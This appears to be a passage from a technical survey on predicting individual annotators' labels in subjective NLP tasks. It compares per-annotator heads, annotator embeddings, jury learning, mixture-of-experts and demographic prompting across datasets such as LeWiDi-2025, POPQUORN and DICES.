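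A separate hate-speech experiment gave almost the same average. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 bilingual annotators labelled 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart, with half the texts switching between English and German. They repeated 74.5% of their labels on average, and switching language did not make them less consistent. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts, so it was a more stable prediction target than a typical annotator's labels.

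Individual repeat rates in that experiment ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. If someone has a stable opinion and only makes random mistakes, their repeat rate on yes-or-no questions can't stay below 50% in the long run, so the person at 20.0% had probably changed how they read the question or the answer options. Crowdwork may also partly explain the low average. The paper cites an abusive-language project in which closely supervised experts reached a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels, compared with 0.49 for these annotators.

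A dataset builder who wants a ceiling should therefore measure it on their own annotators and items. In most papers that report repeat labels, annotators relabeled the items within a single session, but the gap between rounds should be long enough for people to forget their answers. Estimates for one person will be rough. With 50 repeated items and a true repeat rate of 82%, the measured rate will often be off by five points, so the builder should pool the repeats across annotators before comparing a model with the ceiling.

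### LeWiDi-2025 and rankings that change with the metric

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, LeWiDi-2025, compared predictions from fifteen teams on the same held-out labels. Leonardelli and colleagues used four datasets for both of its tasks, predicting soft labels and individual labels. All the test annotators also appeared in training, so the contest used an instance split and did not test how well systems predict the labels of new annotators.

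For individual labels on yes-or-no items, the score was the error rate, the share of an item's annotators whom the system predicted wrongly. For ratings it was the absolute error divided by the length of the scale:

$$\text{distance}(x) = \frac{1}{|A_x|}\sum_{a \in A_x} \frac{|\hat{y}_a(x) - y_a(x)|}{s}$$

where $A_x$ is the set of annotators who labelled $x$ and $s$ is the range, which is 10 for a scale from −5 to 5. The contest averaged both scores over items, so annotators who labelled a lot counted for more. A simple baseline gave every item the most common label in that dataset's training data.

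| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Possible answers | Score | Baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 7,036 | 872 | 1 to 6 | Distance | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| MultiPICo (irony, nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | Ironic or not | Error rate | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase Detection | 500 | 4 | −5 to 5 | Distance | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| VariErr NLI | 500 | 4 | One or more of three | Error rate, adapted for multiple answers | 0.345 | 0.124 |

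Lower scores are better. The large improvements came on the two datasets where the same four people labelled every item. The leading systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, so their scores may overstate what a model can learn from labels alone. On the irony data, only the winning team significantly outperformed the baseline, by less than three percentage points.

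Across all four datasets, the baseline ranked above five of the nine teams for individual labels. This is partly because a team that skipped a dataset received the score of random guessing, but two of those five teams had entered all four. The baseline ignored who the annotator was, and one that predicted each person's most frequent label might well have ranked higher.

For soft labels, the organisers replaced the cross-entropy used in earlier contests. Cross-entropy is the log loss of a predicted distribution against the soft label, and one drawback is that even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split scores 0.97 bits. For categories, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares and is 0 for a perfect prediction. For ratings, they used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each misplaced share by how far it has to move along the scale, so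 predicting 4 when everyone answered 5 gives a smaller error than predicting 1.

A good soft-label score did not guarantee good individual predictions. On the irony data, one team predicted how the annotators would split between labels better than the baseline did, with a soft-label score of 0.466 against 0.518 (lower is better). But its error rate on individual annotators' labels was 0.414, much higher than the baseline's 0.316.

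Model rankings can also change from one score for individual labels to another. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, trained five models that differed only in how they represented the annotator. On the sarcasm data, one model had the smallest distance from the true ratings, another had the best F1, and a third had the best ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model's probabilities rank items. Sarumi and colleagues conclude that which approach looks best depends on the metric.

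The margins in that comparison were small, with F1 scores on the sarcasm data ranging from 23.1 to 23.8. On the irony data, the model with the lowest error rate in the team's own development tests had the highest error rate of the five on the contest's test set. Some of the changes in ranking are therefore probably noise, and when two metrics rank models differently, researchers should first check whether either difference in scores holds on another random split. They should still choose the metric before seeing the results, because with five models and four metrics, almost any approach can come first on at least one metric.

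### What PersEval adds

LeWiDi-2025 did not cover models that must predict labels for new people after training. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) introduces an evaluation framework for this case, which separates the annotators who supply the training labels from the users whose labels the model must predict. The model may receive a user's traits, such as age and nationality, or only an ID. It may also receive a few of the user's labels, during or after training. If it has only an ID, it needs some of these labels.

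By default, PersEval removes the test texts from the training data, but an extended version keeps them with other people's labels. On DICES, the text-only baseline's macro F1 rose from 0.340 in the default version to 0.440 in the extended one. A model that also received demographics beat this baseline by 0.060 in the default version but by only 0.013 in the extended one.

PersEval calculates F1 over all labels together, then separately for each user, each text and each demographic trait. These scores can rank models differently. On tweets about Brexit, without the extended data, the text-only baseline beat a model with annotator information by 0.567 to 0.558 overall, but the model with annotator information led by 0.524 to 0.519 when scores were averaged over users. Neither gap is strong evidence because the dataset has only six annotators, but two papers could report opposite conclusions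 from the same predictions if they used different averages.

When a language model refuses to label hateful text, Lo and colleagues count the answer as wrong, as they do any answer they cannot parse. This is reasonable for a system that has to return a label, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong predictions about the annotator. Reporting the refusal rate separately would fix this. None of PersEval's four levels isolates deviation items, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model can predict dissent has to add that test.

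## Models that learn each annotator from training labels

Datasets often record nothing about an annotator except the labels they gave. Many models therefore take only an item and an annotator ID as input, and learn from the training labels how each annotator tends to answer. The designs differ mainly in how many parameters they have for each annotator, which affects how many labels each annotator has to supply.

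### One output head per annotator

Most of these models use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its relatives as a text encoder. The encoder turns a text into a vector, which in standard BERT is a list of 768 numbers. A small final layer, the output head, turns that vector into a probability for each answer. *Dealing with Disagreements* gives every annotator a separate head on top of one shared encoder. If $h(x)$ is the vector for item $x$, the head for annotator $a$ computes

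$$p_a(\cdot \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W_a h(x) + b_a)$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then minimizes

$$L = -\sum_x \sum_{a \in A_x} \log p_a(y_a(x) \mid x)$$

The inner sum covers only $A_x$, the annotators who labelled $x$, so the empty cells of the grid contribute nothing. Each label adjusts the encoder and the head of the annotator who gave it, so predictions for each annotator benefit from other people's labels through the shared encoder.

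On the Gab hate-speech posts, the 18 heads predicted individual labels with an F1 of 63.2. Eighteen separate BERT models, one per annotator, reached 60.9 and took about seven times as long to train. A single layer with 18 yes-or-no outputs reached 60.7. As the paper describes it, that layer can represent the same predictions as the 18 heads, so the 2.5-point gap between them probably comes from training details or chance.

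These results don't show that the heads predict individuals better than a text-only model does, because the paper scored its ordinary BERT classifier only against majority labels. On those labels, a vote among the heads scored 59.5 and the classifier scored 57.3. Later studies compared the two approaches on individual labels, and the heads did much less well.

### Why twenty labels cannot train a head

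For a yes-or-no question, only the difference between the two outputs matters, so a head amounts to 768 weights and a bias. Suppose an annotator has labelled 20 comments, and hold the encoder fixed for simplicity. The 20 text vectors span at most 20 of the 768 dimensions. You can split the head's weights into two parts,

$$w = w_{\parallel} + w_{\perp}, \qquad w_{\perp} \cdot h(x_i) = 0 \text{ for all 20 comments}$$

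Changing $w_{\perp}$ does not affect predictions on the training comments, so the labels cannot determine it. Ordinary gradient training leaves it at its random starting value, because every update to the weights is a multiple of one of the 20 text vectors. A new comment will usually have some component in the other 748 dimensions, so its prediction depends partly on those random starting values.

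A perfect fit to the 20 labels doesn't show that the model has learned how the annotator labels. If the text vectors are linearly independent, the weights can fit any pattern of 20 answers, even random ones. Overfitting is probably less severe in practice than the number of weights suggests, because fine-tuning concentrates much of the task-relevant information in fewer dimensions.

The problem is worse for answers that annotators rarely give. *Dealing with Disagreements* also tested heads on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for emotions. On average, annotators marked only 1.6% of comments as showing fear, and some had no positive example of an emotion in the training data, so their heads could not learn to predict it. The heads beat the majority-vote classifier at predicting the majority label on two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more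 than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four of six, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

With thousands of annotators, a shortage of labels is a more serious problem than computation, which the paper describes as a likely obstacle. Adding 8,000 heads with two outputs each to an encoder that has 110 million weights would add only about 12 million more.

### One vector per annotator

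The usual remedy is to learn a vector for each annotator and share everything else. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, propose a model called AART, short for Annotator Aware Representations for Texts. It adds the annotator's vector $f(a)$ to the text's vector and passes the sum to one head that serves everyone. On a yes-or-no question, the score for "yes" is

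$$w \cdot (h(x) + f(a)) + b = w \cdot h(x) + w \cdot f(a) + b$$

The annotator affects the prediction only through $w \cdot f(a)$, a single number that is the same for every item. So although $f(a)$ has as many entries as the text vector, its only effect on a prediction is to adjust for how strict the annotator is. AART is then equivalent to a text-only model with one adjustable threshold per annotator.

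This probably explains why AART can handle annotators with few labels. If someone calls 30% of comments toxic, the share in a sample of 20 labels will typically be within about ten percentage points of that, which is close enough to set a rough threshold. But AART cannot learn the pattern in the example of raters A to E. A called only comment 1 toxic and D called only comment 2 toxic, and no pair of thresholds on one shared ranking of the comments can produce both sets of labels.

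AART's training objective has two further terms:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_a \lVert f(a) \rVert + \alpha \sum_{a,a'} L_{\text{contrast}}(a, a')$$

The $\lambda$ term keeps the vectors short, which pulls annotators with few labels towards the average. The $\alpha$ term pulls two annotators' vectors together when they gave the same text the same label, and pushes them apart when they gave it different labels.

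Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with a model that has a separate head for each annotator and with a model that learns majority labels and predicts the same label for every annotator. The scores below are macro F1 on individual labels, averaged over annotators.

| Dataset | Annotators | Mean labels per annotator | Majority-label model | Per-annotator heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
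| MD-Agreement | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| English irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

On all three datasets, the heads did worse than a model that ignores who the annotator is. AART did better, although its one-point lead on irony is within the variation between runs. When the researchers pooled all the MD-Agreement labels, the heads scored 74.2 and the majority-label model 72.0, because pooling gives more weight to prolific workers, whose heads had enough data. On the same dataset, the accuracy gap between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and everyone else was 0.14 for the heads and 0.06 for AART.

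### Letting the annotator vector interact with the text

A model has to combine information about the annotator with the content to learn, for example, that someone is strict about religion and relaxed about politics. *You Are What You Annotate* adds a vector for the annotator to the input before the encoder's layers process the text. The vector is scaled by a weight that depends on both the sentence and the annotator.

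The same paper tries a second vector, built from the annotator's labels. The model learns a vector $v_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and describes the annotator by the average

$$n_a = \sum_k \pi_a(k)\, v_k$$

where $\pi_a(k)$ is the share of the annotator's training labels that were $k$. This vector contains the person's habits and nothing about which texts they objected to. With only two answers, every annotator's vector must lie on the straight line between $v_1$ and $v_2$. The researchers plotted these vectors for MD-Agreement, saw a spectrum of annotators, and suggested that it may reflect political beliefs. It might, but the spectrum would appear whatever made some people call more tweets offensive than others.

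With BERT, the best combination of vectors improved accuracy on all five datasets that had more than 50 annotators.

| Task | Annotators | Text-only accuracy | Best accuracy with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| Emotion | 82 | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Which text is funnier | 1,059 | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Natural language inference | 496 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Offensiveness (MD-Agreement) | 819 | 75.1% | 76.7% |

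On sentiment, which had five possible answers, the habit vector alone reached 62.9%, so most of the largest gain came from knowing how often each person used each answer.

Sarumi and colleagues tested a simpler version, the user token, a learned vector that the model appends to the text as if it were another word. They compared its macro F1 on individual labels with that of a text-only model and a model with a separate head for each annotator.

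| Dataset | Annotators | Mean labels per annotator | Text only | Per-annotator heads | User token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 82 | 2,576 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | 4,807 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| Social Chemistry (moral verdicts) | 2,500 | 47 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| MD-Agreement | 819 | 66 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 77.7 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 1,120 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
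| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 8 | 1,521 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic) | 3 | 943 | 61.7 | 56.6 | 62.1 |

The user token outperformed the heads on all seven datasets, including the two on which heads had originally looked promising. Sparse labels can't fully explain this, since the heads also did worse where six people had each labelled more than a thousand tweets. The heads ran on a different encoder from the other two models, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, these results give little reason to choose heads first.

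Sarumi and colleagues also gave each annotator a second token, which started from the average of the texts that annotator had labelled positive and the average of those labelled negative. Unlike the habit vector, this starting point contains information about content. The second token raised the score on Social Chemistry, where annotators had the fewest labels, from 58.5 to 60.4, but made little difference on the other datasets.

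### Predicting annotators the way a film service predicts viewers

Predicting film ratings involves the same sparse grid, with viewers as rows and films as columns. A classic method, matrix factorization, learns one vector per viewer and one per film, and predicts a rating from their product. For annotation, the method is of little use on a new comment, because a comment without labels has no learned vector. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found that matrix factorization generally did worst on new items among the methods they compared.

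Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, solve this by computing the item's vector from its text. Their model is the predictor behind the system in which a different jury changed 14% of toxicity classifications. It joins the text vector to a vector for the annotator and vectors for the groups the annotator belongs to, such as women or conservatives. The combined vector $z_0$ then passes through layers of the standard form

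$$z_{l+1} = z_0 \odot (W_l z_l + b_l) + z_l$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products let a feature of the text count for some annotators and not for others, which AART's sum cannot do.

The model learns a vector of only 32 numbers for each annotator. Twenty labels alone could not determine that many numbers, but all 17,280 annotators share the layers that process these vectors, so each vector only has to place a person among patterns learned from everyone. The group vectors also help, since each is trained on labels from all the group's members.

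Gordon and colleagues used the Kumar toxicity data, in which most people rated just 20 comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. On 5,000 new comments, a standard classifier with one prediction per comment was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of their model that used annotators' group memberships but not their IDs was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. About 70% of the improvement depended on the person's own labels. The full model also predicted the average rating from ten annotators more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

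It isn't clear how much of this goes beyond each annotator's strictness. Gordon and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' finding that adding one offset per annotator makes a standard toxicity model far more accurate at predicting individuals' labels, but they do not compare their own model with that baseline.

### Groups of annotators that share parameters

Sharing one head among a group of annotators also provides more labels per parameter. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) forms the groups from the labels alone. It measures agreement between each pair of annotators, usually with Cohen's kappa, on the items both have labelled. It then clusters the annotators into three or five groups, takes a majority label within each group, and trains a model or a head on each group's labels.

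Pooling annotators into clusters helps most when some of them label far more items than others. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, one of 11 annotators supplied 7,982 sentiment labels and another only 676. Separate models for each annotator, combined by a vote, scored a macro F1 of 24.0, while models for three clusters scored 51.4. The paper covers 40 datasets, but in 25 of them the same few people labelled everything, so clustering was not possible. Cluster heads beat per-annotator heads on 11 of the other 15.

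All of these scores measure how well the combined predictions match the majority label, so they don't show that clustering predicts individuals better. Everyone in a cluster gets the same prediction, so a lone dissenter's view is lost, much as it would be in a majority vote. The method also needs pairs of annotators who labeled enough of the same items to measure their agreement, which rules out datasets such as POPQUORN.

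Xu and colleagues pool annotators more loosely in DEM-MoE, which is a mixture of experts, a model with several parallel subnetworks and a gate that chooses among them. The model first joins vectors for the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into one input $z$. The gate gives each expert $f_j$ a weight $p_j$, and the model uses only the two or three experts with the highest weights:

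$$\text{output} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(z), \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W z + b)$$

The model has as many experts as demographic groups, but no expert is assigned to a particular group. The gate can send a young woman's and an older man's ratings of the same comment through different experts. It can also do this for two people with identical demographics, because their individual vectors differ.

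Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with other models, including the jury-learning model, the vectors from *You Are What You Annotate* and a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters. They broke down each model's error by annotator attributes such as age and race. DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every attribute on the Kumar toxicity data, and for every attribute except race on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. On ratings of how doctors talk to patients, it had the lowest error or tied for it on every attribute. On email politeness, its best results were ties for the lowest error, for gender and education. The Llama model did best on DICES, where demographics predicted little.

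The jury-learning model did much worse than the other models on the toxicity data, even though its designers had used the same data. This is possibly because only 40% of annotators overlapped between the training and test sets, compared with at least 85% in the other four datasets. If most of the test annotators were new, their individual vectors were useless and the models had to rely on demographics.

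### A contest entry for small and large pools

*twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) describes an entry that encoded the text with a small BERT-style model and passed the annotator's details, such as age, gender and nationality, through a separate layer. A final layer combined the two vectors and predicted the label. The entry came first on both tasks for the paraphrase and inference datasets, which had four annotators each, and in the top five for the sarcasm and irony datasets, which had hundreds.

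| Dataset | Contest baseline | Nguyen and Dang |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase Detection | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| MultiPICo (irony) | 0.316 | 0.319 |

These are errors on individual labels, so lower is better. With four annotators, a few personal details are probably enough to tell everyone apart, so they work like an ID. On the irony data, the model used at most 91 features to describe each of the 506 annotators, too few to give everyone a separate ID, so it mostly learned about demographics. Many sarcasm annotators had no recorded details, and the team filled the gaps with the most common values, which made different people look the same.

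On the two small pools, the input also included the annotator's written explanation of the label the model had to predict. An explanation of why two questions mean the same thing nearly reveals the label.

### Annotators with no training labels

Training updates the learned vector $f(a)$ using the errors on annotator $a$'s labels, so without any labels the vector keeps its random starting value and carries no information about the annotator. A separate head for that annotator has the same problem. Agreement-based clustering cannot assign an annotator to a cluster if they labelled no items in common with anyone else.

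Using an untrained vector can be worse than leaving it out. When *You Are What You Annotate* tested sentiment predictions on new annotators, the text-only model got 43.9% right, the version with annotator vectors 40.8%, and the version with habit vectors 37.0%. AART's extra penalty on vector length would shrink an unused vector to zero, which is safer but leaves the model predicting from the text alone.

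Jury learning and DEM-MoE can still use a new annotator's demographics, but the annotator's own vector adds nothing until it is trained on their labels. In the jury-learning experiment, demographics without an annotator ID supplied less than a third of the improvement. The alternative is to collect some labels from the new annotator and fit only their vector, with the rest of the model frozen. This is quick, but it can't be used for annotators who have no labels.

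### When to learn annotators from their labels

This approach suits a fixed pool whose members each supply many labels, such as an in-house moderation team. For example, the 18 Gab annotators each supplied thousands of labels, and adding the user token raised F1 by eight points. Dataset builders can also use it to predict labels that some annotators didn't give, because those annotators are already in the training data.

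When each person has labeled a couple of hundred items, a user token is a better first choice than separate heads because it takes less compute and has done better in direct comparison. Sarumi and colleagues mostly saw gains level off at about that number of labels. With the 20 to 50 labels per person that are common in crowdsourced data, one threshold per annotator is a good starting point, and a vector is worth adding only if it lowers the error on held-out labels.

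## Describing annotators to the model by demographics

A model cannot learn a vector for an annotator who has not labelled anything, but it might still be able to use a written description of that person. Demographic prompting gives the model an item and a few of the annotator's attributes, such as age, gender, race and education, and the model predicts how that person would label the item. For example, *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used sentences such as "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female", followed by details of the reader's education, politics and religion.

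The method takes little effort, because annotators report their attributes on a short form and one model works for all of them. It can also use whatever a language model has learned about social groups from its training text. A dataset builder could use it to simulate groups that are hard to recruit.

Describing annotators by demographics works poorly when the model hasn't been trained on the task. When Orlikowski and colleagues added demographic attributes to the prompts of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its predictions mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse. The exception was email politeness, where macro F1 rose by about three points. Adding attributes improved the predictions of a 70-billion-parameter version on three tasks and worsened them on two. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on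 the offensiveness part of POPQUORN. Adding demographics lowered the models' AUC, the ranking score, by two to eight percentage points.

### Known annotators and strangers

Orlikowski and colleagues then tested whether training would fix this. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, and kept the four attributes that all five record: age, gender, race and education.

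| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels | Annotators who share the most common profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 16 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 17 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 24 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 86 |

For each task, they fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's attributes, the text with an annotator ID, and the text with both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences, and measured macro F1 on individual labels.

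On new texts from annotators seen in training, attributes beat the text-only baseline in all five tasks. IDs beat the baseline by much more, and adding attributes to them made no real difference. On annotators who did not appear in training, the gains from attributes, IDs or both were negligible. IDs could not have helped with these annotators, but attributes should have if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate emails, because the training data included plenty of other older women.

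The explanation is that few annotators share a profile. Two genders, ten age bands, five races and four levels of education make 400 combinations, which is more than the number of annotators in three of the five datasets. Many annotators therefore have a unique profile, which works as an ID. Orlikowski and colleagues found the largest gains among annotators with unique profiles and no consistent gain among those with the most common ones.

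Orlikowski and colleagues mention, as an alternative explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their labels more strongly. The test on new annotators can't rule this out, because the model can't learn about a profile that isn't in its training data. But the model had the most evidence about groups with common profiles, and it learned almost nothing from them.

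### Why Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite

Two years earlier, Fleisig and colleagues had found that including demographics improved predictions, while including annotator IDs made them worse. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 123-million-parameter relative of BERT, on the 0-to-4 ratings in the Kumar toxicity data. Some versions also received the annotator's survey answers about their life online, including whether they had seen toxic content and whether they considered it a problem.

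| Input | Mean absolute error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and ID | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Text, demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

The most likely reason for the conflict is that this particular model could not use an ID. The jury-learning model of Gordon and colleagues was much more accurate with IDs than without them on the same data. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model benefits more from descriptive text than from an arbitrary category. Labels were also scarce, at about 20 per annotator, compared with averages of 41 to 350 in the five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Scarcity can't fully explain the conflict, though, because Gordon and colleagues had the same few labels.

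The data did not record who gave each label, so Fleisig and colleagues created annotator IDs by assigning a number to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person, so most IDs matched a single annotator, and the written descriptions were nearly unique too. If the test comments were a random sample, almost every test annotator had rated other comments in the training data, and part of the gain from descriptions may have come from the model recognising individual annotators. Testing on annotators absent from the training data would show how large that part is.

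Some of the other results suggest that training was unstable. Adding only the annotator's gender gave an error of 1.0, well above the 0.88 for text alone, although a model can in principle ignore an attribute that doesn't help. The most useful single item was whether the annotator thinks toxic posts are a problem, which is not very surprising because that question is closely related to rating the toxicity of a particular post. A model that combined this answer with race and social media use performed as well as the one with all the demographics.

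### When demographics help with new annotators

Cai and Zafarani studied when demographics do help predict the labels of annotators who are not in the training data. They made 1,400 random splits of the Measuring Hate Speech data, each holding out both comments and annotators, and trained a small classifier with and without demographics on every split. Demographics helped more when annotators disagreed little about the training comments and a lot about the test comments. With three answer options, the gain from demographics correlated at −0.32 with disagreement in training and 0.26 with disagreement in testing. The gain also tended to be larger when the training set was larger, and when it included more of the test annotators' attribute combinations.

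In a separate comparison on a favourable split, AUC rose from 64.7% to 66.0% with real demographics but fell to 64.5% with shuffled ones. The gain therefore depended on matching each annotator with their own profile. Shuffling is an easy control to run, and anyone who reports a benefit from demographics should include it.

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that consults demographics mainly when the text leaves it unsure:

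$$z = z_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $z_{\text{text}}$ holds the text-only model's score for each answer, and $r$ is a correction that the model computes from the text and the demographics. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with $u$, the text-only model's uncertainty. The constant $\tau$ sets the level of uncertainty at which the correction takes effect, and $T$ sets how gradually it does so.

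This design raised AUC by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points over text alone for new annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech data, and no other fine-tuned model gained more than 0.6. On POPQUORN the gains reached 7.5 points. Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference to POPQUORN's contentious comments and small number of training texts. But their POPQUORN test also used annotators who appeared in the training data, and a model can identify many of those 262 people from their profiles. The larger gains may therefore come from recognising individuals, the effect that Orlikowski and colleagues found.

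### Effects too small to see in one person

Demographics might still carry a real signal that is too weak to matter for a single label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, make this idea precise by splitting each label into three parts:

$$y_a(x) = c(x) + \delta(x, z_a) + \varepsilon_a(x)$$

The label $y_a(x)$ is 1 if annotator $a$ finds item $x$ offensive and 0 otherwise. The item baseline $c(x)$ is the share of a broad population who would find the item offensive. The demographic shift $\delta(x, z_a)$ is the difference between that share and the share among people with the annotator's profile $z_a$, positive when the profile's share is higher. The personal residual $\varepsilon_a(x)$ is the annotator's label minus the share for their profile. Suppose 30% of the population finds a joke offensive, but 45% of people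 with a certain profile do. The baseline is 0.30 and the shift is 0.15. The residual is 0.55 for someone with that profile who finds the joke offensive and −0.45 for someone with that profile who doesn't.

A model that knows only the item and the profile can at best predict the sum of baseline and shift, $p_a(x) = c(x) + \delta(x, z_a)$. Now compare the average prediction for $n$ annotators with their average label. If the residuals are independent of each other and of the predictions, and all have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

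$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{p})^2\big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where bars denote averages over the annotators. Demographic information can reduce only the model's error in estimating $\bar{p}$. The $\sigma^2/n$ term is noise that no profile explains, and it shrinks as the number of people grows.

In a hypothetical case, people with the same profile split about 72 to 28, which gives a residual variance of 0.2, and demographics cut the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02.

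| Annotators averaged | Remaining noise | Error without demographics | Error with demographics | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 29% |

The improvement is 0.01 in every row. For a single annotator, the noise is 20 times as large as the improvement and hides it, but when 50 annotators are averaged, the improvement is 2.5 times as large as the remaining noise. Averaging reduces the noise without adding information about any annotator.

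The calculation assumes that residuals are independent, but annotators recruited from one website may share views that their profiles don't record. If their residuals have a correlation of 0.05, the noise at 50 annotators is about 0.014, and adding more annotators can't bring it below 0.01.

Demographic effects in real data are about as small as in the example. Across DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, Wang and colleagues found that no single attribute explains more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same item, which is at most about 0.012 if that variation is 0.2. The rate at which two annotators agreed differed by at most 3.1 percentage points depending on whether they came from the same demographic group.

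Combinations of attributes could explain more than single attributes. Zhang and Coltekin argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that finer-grained attributes account better for people's perspectives. This is plausible, but a finer profile is also more likely to fit only one annotator, so the claim should be tested on new annotators.

### Gains for groups and populations

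Wang and colleagues compared predictions at three levels: the individual label, the average label within a demographic group, and the average over all of an item's annotators. They prompted nine models, including Llama and Qwen models of up to 122 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model no demographics, a list of demographic attributes, or the list with an instruction to reason about how the attributes might matter. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive cases, so guessing scores 50%.

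| | No demographics | Attributes listed | Attributes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Group majorities, balanced accuracy | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Population majorities, balanced accuracy | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Group averages, squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Population averages, squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

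For individuals the differences are close to zero. They are clearer for groups and clearest for populations, as the formula predicts.

The squared errors probably overstate what demographics contribute. A text-only model gets the same input for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answers will vary little and their average will usually be close to 0 or 1. On a post that 40% of people find offensive, an average of 0 has a squared error of 0.16. A model whose answers vary can average close to 0.4 even if it is wrong about which people are offended.

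The same experiment allows a fairer comparison, because the models also estimated directly what share of people would find each post offensive. Without any demographics, these estimates had a squared error of 0.065, about half that of the best averaged votes. When Wang and colleagues averaged the estimates made for an item's different annotators, listing attributes reduced the error to 0.051 and reasoning reduced it to 0.050. Single estimates improved less, from 0.067 to 0.059 with reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from averaging many answers to slightly different prompts. Shuffling the profiles would show how much comes from averaging and how much from real knowledge about groups. For now, asking the model directly is the better choice for someone who only needs the population's split than polling simulated individuals.

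### What reasoning about the audience adds

In the reasoning version, the model writes a short passage on whether people like this annotator would read the post differently from the general population. It then outputs a shift of +1 for more offended, −1 for less offended, or 0 for no difference. Models that received only the list of attributes also had to output a shift, but it was 0 for the vast majority of items, so they apparently made little use of the list.

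With reasoning, the stated shifts followed the real tendencies of groups to be more or less easily offended. Annotators from Japan rate fewer posts as offensive than average, but in one case a trained model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a post that touched on a sensitive part of history. Such successes are rare. On items where a group departs from its usual tendency, the shifts were in the right direction less than four percentage points more often than chance.

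The clearer benefit of reasoning is that models less often predict that nearly everyone will agree. Without demographics, models predicted for 37.1% of the items that under 10% of people would be offended. That share fell to 26.9% with listed attributes and 25.6% with reasoning, while the true share was 16.8%. The estimates improved most on items that split the annotators fairly evenly.

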